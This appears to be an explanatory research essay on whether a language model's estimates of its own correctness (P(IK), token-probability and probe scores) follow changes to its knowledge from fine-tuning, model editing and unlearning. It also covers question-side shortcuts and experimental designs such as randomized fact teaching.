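# Testing whether a language model's predictions of its own correctness follow changes in what it knows

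## What a model's prediction of its own correctness is

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next token at each step. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine those probabilities and therefore which questions the model answers correctly. Before the model answers a question, a user can ask it how likely it is to answer correctly. Such an estimate, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, is called a self-assessment. With a reliable self-assessment, software built around the model could let it answer when the number is high, and otherwise search for the information or send the question to a stronger model.

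The question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" comes from QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions that Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled in *The Mirage of Model Editing* to test methods of correcting a model's mistakes. The right answer is Horacio Coppola. If a model gives another name, and a researcher then alters its weights so that it answers "Horacio Coppola", the model's predicted chance of being correct should rise, even though the question is the same. If the prediction doesn't change, it was misleading either before the edit or after it.

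### Correctness depends on the weights

Correctness here depends on both the question and the model. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write $\theta$ for a model's weights and $Y_\theta(q)$ for its correctness on question $q$, which is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model produces this answer greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. Its self-assessment is $J_\theta(q)$, a score between 0 and 1. When an update changes $\theta$ to $\tilde\theta$, the new score $J_{\tilde\theta}(q)$ has to match $Y_{\tilde\theta}(q)$, regardless of what the old model would have answered.

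Other researchers sample many answers to each question and take the fraction that are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1, meaning in proportion to the model's own probabilities. A model that is right 20 times in 30 then has a correctness of 0.67 on that question, whereas the greedy rule would give 1 or 0. The fraction can mislead when guesses are likely to be right. For example, if asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, a model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four.

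Both definitions also rely on a grader. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared automatic graders with blind labels for 240 randomly chosen replies. A language model grader agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, but a rule-based string-matching grader agreed on only 83.8%. Grading errors may therefore account for some of a model's apparent errors in self-assessment.

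### Three ways to obtain the score

The cheapest method reads the score off the model's token probabilities. Fu and colleagues ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

$$J_\theta(q) = \frac{P_\theta(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P_\theta(\text{yes} \mid q) + P_\theta(\text{no} \mid q)}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, which ignores the remaining 0.60 spread over other tokens. Moon uses lettered options instead and averages the score over both orders of the options, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. A score of 0.75 does not necessarily mean a 75% chance of being right. Moon treats such scores as probabilities only after recalibrating them on questions with known outcomes.

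In a second method, the model states a percentage. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that a few worked examples in the prompt would help these models on unfamiliar tasks, but saw no major gain in early experiments and did not pursue the idea. In other versions of the method, the model sees an answer as well as the question before it gives a percentage. Moon asks for the percentage after the model has answered, so the model is judging an answer it has already given. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the prompt includes the official correct answer, and the model estimates how often its own answers would match it. In one example, all five sampled answers picked the same wrong option, so the right estimate was 0.

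The third method uses the model's activations instead of its words. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, and a researcher can train a small classifier (a "probe") to predict success from them. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A probe may pick up something shallow, such as the length of the question or the presence of certain words. To check for this, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares its probes with a baseline that uses only word statistics and token counts. A probe also has its own weights, so if someone updates the model without updating the probe, the probe still applies a rule fitted to the old model.

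### P(IK), the original version

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the version of this prediction that most later work builds on. They called it P(IK), for "probability that I know". It is the probability a model assigns to answering a question correctly, without being shown a proposed answer. They distinguished it from P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct.

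To train P(IK), they took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and put ten solved examples before each so that the model would answer in a format that string comparison could grade. They drew the 30 answers, graded them, and turned each into a training example consisting of the question and a label, "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers thus appeared 20 times with "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a "value head" to the model, an extra output that produces a single number, and trained the head and the whole model together to predict the labels. They read the number at the last token of the question.

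The duplicated labels look clumsy but have a simple effect. For the question with 20 right answers, the training loss as a function of the predicted probability $p$ is

$$-20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest where $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, that is, at $p = 2/3$. Training on yes-or-no labels pushes the head towards the model's actual success rate. (The labels describe the model as it was before this training, which altered all its weights, so the match with "present weights" is slightly loose.)

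On TriviaQA questions held back from training, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was quite good at distinguishing the questions it could answer from those it could not, and its probabilities were close to how often it was actually correct. This ability transferred only partly to other kinds of task. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant encyclopedia article. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that their training might be teaching the model how hard questions are in general rather than what it knows.

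Later work uses "P(IK)" in different senses. Moon's P(IK) comes from a prompt, without any training. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* uses the term for the measured share of right answers among 20 samples, which is what a self-assessment is meant to predict.

### Ranking, calibration and two kinds of error

Suppose a model answers six questions, three of them correctly, and two methods each produce a self-assessment for every question. The scores are invented.

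| Question | Model's answer | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | right | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Who was the third president of the United States? | right | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Where are the intercostal muscles? | right | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| To whom was Grete Stern married? | wrong | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013? | wrong | 0.85 | 0.33 |
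| Which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US in December 1993? | wrong | 0.82 | 0.33 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong, with ties counting half. Three right and three wrong answers make nine such pairs. Method A orders all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1, the maximum. Method B orders four correctly, ties four and reverses one, so its AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

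Calibration is agreement between the scores and how often the model is right. Method B does better than Method A on this measure, reversing their earlier order. Method A's scores average 0.90, although the model is right only half the time. Method B is perfectly calibrated, because the model gets two of the three questions scored 0.67 right and one of the three scored 0.33. A method that gave all six questions 0.5 would also be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for choosing between the questions.

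Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins (Kadavath and colleagues use ten, with equal numbers in each) and averaging the gap between the mean prediction and the success rate in each bin. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, reflects both calibration and ranking, and lower is better. Method B gets 0.22 and Method A gets 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. But Method A is easier to fix, because stretching its scores over a wider range without changing their order would correct the calibration and leave the AUROC at 1, while Method B would still rank questions in the wrong order after any such change.

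Acting on a score requires a cutoff, which Fu and colleagues set at 0.5. They call a prediction of success on a question the model gets wrong an illusion, and a prediction of failure on a question it gets right an omission. Method A has an illusion on all three wrong answers and no omissions. Method B has one illusion (Grete Stern) and one omission (the intercostal muscles). The illusion rate is the number of illusions divided by the number of wrong answers, and the omission rate is the number of omissions divided by the number of right answers. Both rates depend on the cutoff. At 0.9, Method A would make no mistakes.

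A model can have a good AUROC and still mispredict most of its wrong answers or most of its right ones. Before any update, Fu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.819 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. This was the highest of the seven models they compared, but the model predicted success on 62% of the questions it got wrong. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.739 and tended to err in the opposite direction. It predicted success on only 8% of the questions it got wrong, but predicted failure on 68% of those it got right.

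These measures can also improve when no self-assessment changes. Suppose a researcher corrects the model's answer about Grete Stern and Method B's scores all stay the same. Its score of 0.67 on that question was an illusion, but now counts as a successful prediction because the model's answer is correct. Method B's AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.88, and it has no illusions left. A better AUROC after an update is therefore weak evidence that self-assessment followed the update. To test that, one has to check whether the scores on the changed questions moved.

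### How researchers change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the most familiar way to change what a model knows. It continues the model's training on questions paired with the answers to be learned, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 2 (two columns in $B$, two rows in $A$) has 49,152. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original model exactly, which makes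 it easy to compare the model before and after a change.

Direct editing aims at a single fact. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found that certain layers in the middle of the network matter most for recalling a fact about a named subject, and they treat one matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table: multiplied by a vector that stands for the subject (the key $k_*$), it returns a vector that carries what the model has stored about it. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME first computes the key by averaging the layer's activations for "Space Needle" over a number of random contexts. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model say "Paris", and finally replaces the matrix with

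$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys the layer commonly receives and is used to limit the edit's effect on other facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, accuracy on the edited facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7% and accuracy on rephrased versions rose to 89.7%, while accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed.

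An edit can change correctness in either direction. The Space Needle edit turns a right answer into a wrong one, while the 10,000 MEMIT edits supplied true facts. An edit can also fail. Yang and colleagues applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. When the edited model answered freely, it was right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the roughly 96% that earlier evaluations had reported. Those evaluations had fed the model the correct answer's tokens during generation and cut its output off at the correct length. An experiment on self-assessment therefore has to ask the edited question again and check the answer, since a score that stays low after a failed edit is accurate.

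Unlearning goes the other way and tries to remove knowledge. The researcher divides the data into a forget set and a retain set, and the ideal, as *KUDA* (2026) formulates it, is a model that behaves as if its training had never included the forget set. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so a common shortcut adjusts the existing weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}},$$

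where each $L$ measures how badly the model predicts that set and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the forgetting. In an example from Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a model knew that NHS Scotland staff had accepted a pay rise of 6.5% from April 2023. After unlearning it answered 7%, a perfectly plausible figure with no sign of ignorance about it. Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the supposedly removed knowledge is still there in some form, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that such methods may suppress knowledge without deleting it. For someone trying to keep dangerous information out of a model, that is a serious defect. For self-assessment it matters less, because correctness depends on the answer the model now gives, and 7% is wrong whether or not 6.5% survives somewhere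 in the weights.

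## How much the question alone can explain

Someone who had never used the model in the six-question table above could probably have guessed most of its results. Many pages discuss *Pride and Prejudice* and very few discuss a state's rodeo hall of fame, so even without access to the weights, a reader could predict that the model would get the question about the novel right and the one about the hall of fame wrong. According to the question-only explanation, a model's self-assessment is the same kind of guess. It depends only on features of the question that any reader could use, and it is accurate because those features also predict which questions the model gets wrong.

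The explanation is harder to dismiss if the reader can also see the model's past results. A teacher who has marked ten of a student's history tests can predict the score on the eleventh fairly well without knowing whether the student has learned any particular date. A model trained on its own graded answers, as in Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), is in a similar position. If it does badly on history, it could learn to give every history question a low score, including the few it can answer.

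### What a question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, looked for such clues in the datasets researchers use to test self-assessment. One clue is the question's topic. ParaRel, a set of 25,133 short factual prompts, covers 31 domains, and the success rate of LLaMA-3-8B (an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters) tends towards 0 or 1 within a domain. A classifier that only recognises the domain can therefore often predict whether the model will answer correctly. It will still fail on exceptions, such as questions about Abraham Lincoln when the model knows a lot about him but is otherwise weak on history.

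A question's format also affects how likely a model is to answer it correctly. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a blind guess at a name or a number is almost always wrong. On Mintaka, a collection of 20,000 trivia-style questions, LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but 40% of those with a numerical answer.

Incomplete answer keys are a more awkward clue because they are unrelated to what the model knows. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often with "field of work" questions, a predictor can improve its AUROC by predicting failure on all of them, but it will lose that advantage once someone corrects the key.

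The rarity of a question's subject is probably the first clue people would use to predict whether a model will answer correctly, but rarity is difficult to measure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring it in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. For each of 1,000 factual questions, they computed how well the question's text matched documents retrieved from outside sources. This score correlated at only 0.034 with how often OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly. The correlation is probably low because matching documents is a poor measure of rarity, though rarity may instead matter less than it seems on a dataset of hard questions.

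### A small encoder as the uninformed reader

Listing clues one at a time will miss some, so Seo and colleagues tried to measure their combined effect with a predictor that sees the question but knows almost nothing itself. They call the result the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask LLaMA-3-8B every question and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record LLaMA's activations at the point where its answer begins (4,096 numbers) and train a small neural network to predict the marks from them. This is an ordinary probe, and its AUROC may reflect both the question and the model.
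3. Pass the same questions through Sentence-BERT, an encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector representing its general meaning. Train a second network of the same design to predict LLaMA's marks from these vectors.
4. Take the second network's AUROC as the AQE. Subtract it from the probe's AUROC and credit the remainder to information about the model.

The encoder can distinguish a question about chemistry from one about sport, but it is too small to store many facts, and the few it stores are unlikely to match LLaMA's. So if the encoder predicts LLaMA's results well, LLaMA's knowledge of the particular fact can't be the reason.

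It predicted them well, with an AQE of 0.826 on ParaRel, 0.701 on HotpotQA, 0.694 on Explain, 0.684 on HaluEval, 0.681 on SimpleQuestions and 0.667 on Mintaka. On most of these datasets, a predictor can reach an AUROC of about 0.7 without using the model's activations, though such a score might be mistaken for decent self-assessment.

In the ParaRel test, the training and test questions came from the same 15 domains. When Seo and colleagues tested the encoder on the other 16 domains, its AUROC fell to 0.576, not much better than guessing. Its accuracy was 55%, below the 60% it would have scored by always predicting success. The encoder had evidently learned mostly how often LLaMA answers correctly in particular domains, and little about what makes a question hard in general.

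The table compares the two predictors on ParaRel and on Explain, where the task is to describe a subject. The 70B rows are for a larger LLaMA model.

| Test | Question alone | Activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains, 8B | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains, 8B | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| ParaRel, same domains, 70B | 0.870 | 0.899 | 0.029 |
| ParaRel, new domains, 70B | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.154 |
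| Explain, same domains, 8B | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains, 8B | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel's familiar domains, the 8B model's probe beats guessing by 0.388, and the question alone accounts for 0.326 of that (84%). On new domains, the question's share is 37%. In every row, the activations add something beyond the question. Seo and colleagues conclude that a probe makes more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are gone, and the ParaRel rows fit that conclusion. The Explain rows show the opposite, which the researchers take as a sign that probes transfer poorly when answers are long.

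Their other result may be better evidence for information about the model. They told LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word and used the average probability of its most likely first tokens as the score. This score reached an AUROC of 0.731 on ParaRel's new domains, higher than the probe with its 4,096 inputs, and a slightly lower 0.692 on the familiar domains. A single number can encode little about the topic, but it could still reflect the question, since a question with many acceptable answers will spread the probabilities out whether or not the model knows the subject.

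### What the subtraction assumes

AQE treats the two contributions as if they add up:

$$A(\text{question and model}) \approx A(\text{question}) + A(\text{model}),$$

where $A$ is a measure such as AUROC. This can't be literally true of AUROC, because two useless predictors would score 0.5 each and make a perfect one together. Subtracting gets round that problem if one reads the result as a gain, with zero meaning no contribution. It does not get round overlap.

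Suppose that information about the model, used alone, would give an AUROC of 0.80 on ParaRel's familiar domains. (The real figure is unknown.) That would be 0.30 better than guessing, but adding the same information to a predictor that already scores 0.826 from the question raises the AUROC by only 0.062. Seo and colleagues describe their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides credit among factors that work together. A full Shapley value would average the two gains and give 0.18. AQE uses only the gain from adding the model information last, so the question gets credit for everything the two have in common. This overlap is probably large, since a model usually does badly in a domain because it lacks the facts. The 0.062 is therefore likely to be an underestimate, and the rise to 0.128 on new domains may only mean that the overlap was smaller there.

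The choice of encoder biases the result in the opposite direction. A small encoder may miss features of the question that a stronger one would detect, such as an obscure name or a combination of two facts. LLaMA's activations describe the question in much more detail, so some of the remaining 0.128 could come from this extra detail rather than from any signal about what LLaMA knows. The method doesn't show which of the two biases is larger.

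The encoder's predictions also involve some information about LLaMA, because the second network learns from LLaMA's marks. Someone who says "I'm bad at history" knows something about themselves, but Seo and colleagues would count the equivalent in a model as awareness of the question. Whether it counts as self-knowledge is partly a matter of definition. However, a record of marks by topic can't show which history questions the model would get right despite being bad at history.

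### Labels that no model can change

Some datasets go further and use labels that don't depend on the model at all. SelfAware, designed to measure whether models know what they don't know, tests whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions are philosophical, subjective or otherwise without a settled answer, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?"

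Seo and colleagues object that the label is the same for every model. The question about mountains is unanswerable for a model with 1 billion parameters, for one with 70 billion and for a human, however much they know about mountains. In the notation used earlier, the label is $Y(q)$ rather than $Y_\theta(q)$. A change in what a model knows can't change the right response, so there is nothing for a self-assessment to track. A lookup table could get a perfect score without ever answering a question.

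The objection seems decisive to me only against claims of self-knowledge, since spotting questions that have no answer is still a useful skill for a chatbot.

 

Sorting questions in this way is a test of reading comprehension, and a model could do it very well without being able to predict which ordinary trivia questions it will get wrong.

### Whether a model has an advantage in judging itself

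A large language model makes a much better reader than a 22.7-million-parameter encoder. If self-assessment draws on something private, a model should predict its own results better than an equally capable outsider can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They gave a predictor the question and the name of a target model, without the target's answer, and fine-tuned it on roughly 10,000 graded examples to say whether the target would be right. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, each learned to predict both themselves and each other. These are the AUROCs on about 3,500 further questions:

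| Target | Qwen2.5-72B predicts | Llama3-70B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicts its own correctness better than Llama predicts Qwen's, by 0.031 AUROC, but Qwen also predicts Llama's correctness slightly better than Llama does. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out the effect of Qwen being the better predictor overall and leaves an advantage for self-prediction of just over 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B. All three estimates are positive, but any private advantage in this experiment is tiny, and with this many test questions a single AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.01.

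(The accuracy figures are less informative. The predictors were right about 83% of the time for Qwen and 78% for Llama, which is also roughly how often the two models answer MMLU questions correctly. Always predicting success would have done as well.)

Xiao and colleagues then trained one predictor, a "Generalized Correctness Model" based on Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. Given only the question, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's record, which suggests that different models tend to miss the same questions. Their most striking results come from a version that also reads the target model's answer. Its AUROC for Llama3-70B was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). But a predictor that sees the answer can check it against its own knowledge, so this comparison is weak evidence about predictions made before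 answering.

The missing advantage in self-prediction is evidence against information that only the model itself can use, but it does not show that the predictors relied on topic and format. Each model could be checking whether it knows the answer itself. Because Qwen and Llama learned from much of the same public text, that check would predict the other model's success almost equally well. Similarly, a person who can't name Grete Stern's husband may reasonably guess that a friend can't either. The training may also have favoured easy clues in the question, leaving a weaker internal signal unused. Separating these possibilities requires questions where one model knows the fact and an otherwise similar model does not.

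### Evidence for something beyond the question

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests surface features directly with a baseline built from word statistics and token counts. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered a trivia question, gave a verdict on whether that answer was correct, and then answered again. A probe on the activations just after the first answer predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The baseline, which used 100 word weights each for the question and the answer, scored 0.564 on the verdict, 0.564 on whether the model would change its answer, and 0.585 on whether the second answer would be right.

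These low scores don't refute the question-only explanation, because they are for predicting what the model would say or do about an existing answer, rather than predicting before it answers whether it will be right. A hundred word weights also describe a question more crudely than a sentence encoder's vector does. On the last target, the probe itself scored only 0.614 among the wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, so there was little gap to explain.

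A second, more persuasive check in the same work used a regression (a formula that weighs several predictors at once) to predict whether Gemma would change its answer. The regression included each question's measured success rate over 20 samples, and adding the probe still raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958. The activations therefore contain information beyond how hard the question is for this model, although that information may exist only once there is an answer to evaluate.

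Features of the question explained little of GPT-4o's decision to abstain in a study by Kumaran and colleagues. They first recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen answer on each of the 1,000 questions, then asked the questions again and allowed it to abstain. In a regression, this probability had an effect about ten times as large as that of any other predictor, including difficulty, the document-matching score and ten summary measures of the question's meaning.

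But the experiment's difficulty measure was GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled. That is closer to a measure of correctness than to a property of the question, and it barely predicted abstention. Declining 57% of the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 64% to 69%. Its option probabilities separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.90), so a strict cutoff on them would have raised accuracy far more. The experiment is good evidence that an internal signal affects behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour follows what the model knows.

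*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models through their decisions instead of asking them to assess themselves. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. A model with a usable sense of its own knowledge should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could compare its decisions with its earlier results.

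He controlled for question difficulty with partial correlation, which removes whatever other variables can predict from two variables and then correlates what is left. The controls included topic, answer type or human difficulty ratings (depending on the dataset), question length and the share of characters that aren't letters. Where token probabilities were available, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between delegating and being wrong never exceeded 0.3, though it was reliably above zero for many models. For multiple-choice questions he also used entropy, a measure of how widely a model spread its probability over the options, and its partial correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Models could also succeed when they output only the decision,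 so the signal doesn't depend on writing out an answer.

The same data contain good evidence for the question-only explanation. Together, the controls often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the individual cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the opposite direction from what the model's accuracy would justify. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. These models seem to have relied on a general idea of which questions are hard, even where it didn't match their own performance.

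### Why a list of controls stays incomplete

A partial correlation of 0.3 is evidence of self-knowledge only if the controls capture everything relevant about the question. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the Delegate Game, acknowledges that controlling for unknown confounds could always lower the figure further. Even if the controls include every relevant feature, measuring those features imperfectly can leave some of the question's influence in the correlation.

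Suppose a question's true difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with the model being wrong and 0.6 with its decision to delegate, and that nothing else connects the two. The model has no self-knowledge, but delegation and error will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Now suppose the researcher's difficulty measure has a correlation of 0.7 with true difficulty. Its correlation with each of the other variables is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the partial correlation is

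$$\frac{0.36 - 0.42^2}{1 - 0.42^2} \approx 0.22.$$

That would look like modest introspection, and it is not far below the highest value Ackerman found for correctness. The entropy result is harder to explain this way, because true difficulty would need a correlation of about 0.81 with both variables to produce a partial correlation of 0.5 after controlling for the same imperfect measure.

Controls can also remove too much. A model's estimate of how many people know a fact may depend on whether the model knows it. If so, controlling for the estimate removes some of the signal under study. Adding more controls therefore doesn't always make the result more accurate.

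Controlling for features of the question also has no clear stopping point. Any pattern in a question's wording, subject or how it ended up in a dataset can predict errors, and a regression corrects only for the patterns someone has measured, in the form they were measured. Sentence encoders catch some unlisted patterns but miss others. Even after Seo and colleagues removed Mintaka's yes-or-no and numerical questions and separated its domains, their encoder still had an AUROC of 0.616, from features they could not identify. Changing only the model's weights while keeping the question the same holds all of the question's features constant, including those nobody has listed.

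## What changing the model while keeping the question fixed can show

Suppose a model gets the question about Grete Stern's husband wrong and gives it a self-assessment of 0.30. After training, it answers correctly and gives a self-assessment of 0.80 in response to exactly the same prompt. The argument that the question alone can't explain this rise has three premises:

1. If a self-assessment is a fixed function of the question's text, it has the same value before and after a change to the model's weights.
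2. The change to the weights alters whether the model answers the question correctly.
3. The self-assessment moves with correctness, rising on questions the model has learned to answer and falling on questions it can no longer answer.

Therefore, the self-assessment is not a fixed function of the question's text.

Premise 1 is true by definition. If $J_\theta(q) = f(q)$ for every setting of the weights, then $J_{\tilde\theta}(q) = f(q)$ too. In practice, the researcher also has to keep the rest of the prompt and the method of reading the score the same. If the score is a percentage that the model generates, it may vary between runs even with the same weights, so the researcher has to average over several runs.

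In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) simulated confidence scores that stay fixed while the model changes. They used open models with published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. For each pair of checkpoints, they collected the questions that one answered correctly and the other incorrectly, and called this a knowledge contrast set. They then took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and reused those scores for later checkpoints. On the full set of TriviaQA questions, the reused scores had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. On the contrast sets, their AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is chance level, because every question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and had the same score both times.

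Researchers need to check premise 2 for every question, since an edit can fail. If they select questions because the model has just got them wrong, the model will get some of them right the next time without having learned anything, because it already answered those correctly some of the time. Measuring the success rate over many sampled answers, before and after the change, reduces this problem.

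If a model's self-assessment changes after training while the question stays the same, this shows only that the self-assessment is not a fixed function of the question. Almost any training will shift it a little, because it depends on the model's weights, and even a shift in the wrong direction would rule out a fixed function. A more plausible question-only explanation is that the model judges questions by their topic or apparent difficulty, and training has changed the rule it uses. Most of the work in designing an experiment is ruling out explanations of this kind.

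### A new rule for the whole topic

A model that has just learned 500 facts about geography might start giving high scores to all geography questions. Its self-assessment would then rise on the 500 questions it had learned to answer, as premise 3 requires. But the model would have only replaced one question-only rule with another, and it would give the same high score to a question about a capital city whether or not it had learned the answer.

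Contrast sets don't rule this out, because nobody chose at random what Wang and colleagues' models would learn between two checkpoints. If a model improved at geography and got worse at sport, a rule that raised all geography scores and lowered all sport scores would do better than 0.5 on the contrast set.

Researchers can solve this problem by choosing at random which facts to teach. They collect questions the model gets wrong and pair those that are alike in topic, wording, rarity and initial self-assessment. The question about Grete Stern might go with one about the husband of another photographer of her generation. They then toss a coin to decide which question in each pair the model will learn to answer. Since the text of the questions doesn't reveal the result of the toss, a rule about topics or difficulty is as likely to favour the untaught question as the taught one, whether the model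 had the rule before training or picked it up during training. The small encoder that predicted LLaMA's results so well from the question alone would also have to guess.

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses the same reasoning to measure memorisation. It compares Wikipedia documents from the training and held-out sets of Pythia, a family of open models. Because the split was random, other influences on memorisation should be spread evenly across the two sets.

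Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that labels computed from a model's activations can still be predictable from the text, so a model's success at predicting them can be misleading. In an earlier experiment, models had learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels that a classifier computed from their own activations. The classifier separated descriptions of ethical violations from harmless ones. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier, its output still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the input's word embeddings (the vectors a model starts from, before processing) did as well as the models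 or better.

With random assignment, the main comparison has to include every question chosen for teaching, even if the model learns only 70% of the facts taught. The facts it learns are probably the easier ones, so dropping the other 30% would make the two groups differ again. The two facts in a pair also have to be unrelated enough that learning one doesn't help with the other.

Detecting a small effect takes many pairs. If the difference in score changes within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.3, a researcher needs about 280 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. About 18 pairs are enough if the average difference is 0.2.

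### A general rise in "yes"

Training on hundreds of confident answers may make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question about its abilities. The untaught question in each pair measures this drift, and the researcher can subtract it:

$$(\bar J_{\text{taught, after}} - \bar J_{\text{taught, before}}) - (\bar J_{\text{untaught, after}} - \bar J_{\text{untaught, before}}).$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses it to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict that passage. The subtraction is valid if both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the teaching, an assumption known as parallel trends. Random assignment makes this true apart from chance differences. If the comparison group is chosen another way, the assumption may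 not hold.

The best evidence that such drift can be large comes from experiments on concept injection. A researcher computes a vector that represents a concept, such as oceans, adds it to the model's activations, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. These experiments don't change the weights or concern correctness, but they often use the same measure as self-assessment experiments, the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

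In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected ten concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at eight layers and five strengths. They measured the log-odds of "yes", $\ln(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no}))$, which are zero when the two answers are equally likely. Without an injection, the log-odds were −3.96, equivalent to a score of about 0.02. The strongest injection in the earliest layer raised them by 3.19, to a score of about 0.32. After an adjustment for the model's usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect these injections 97.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

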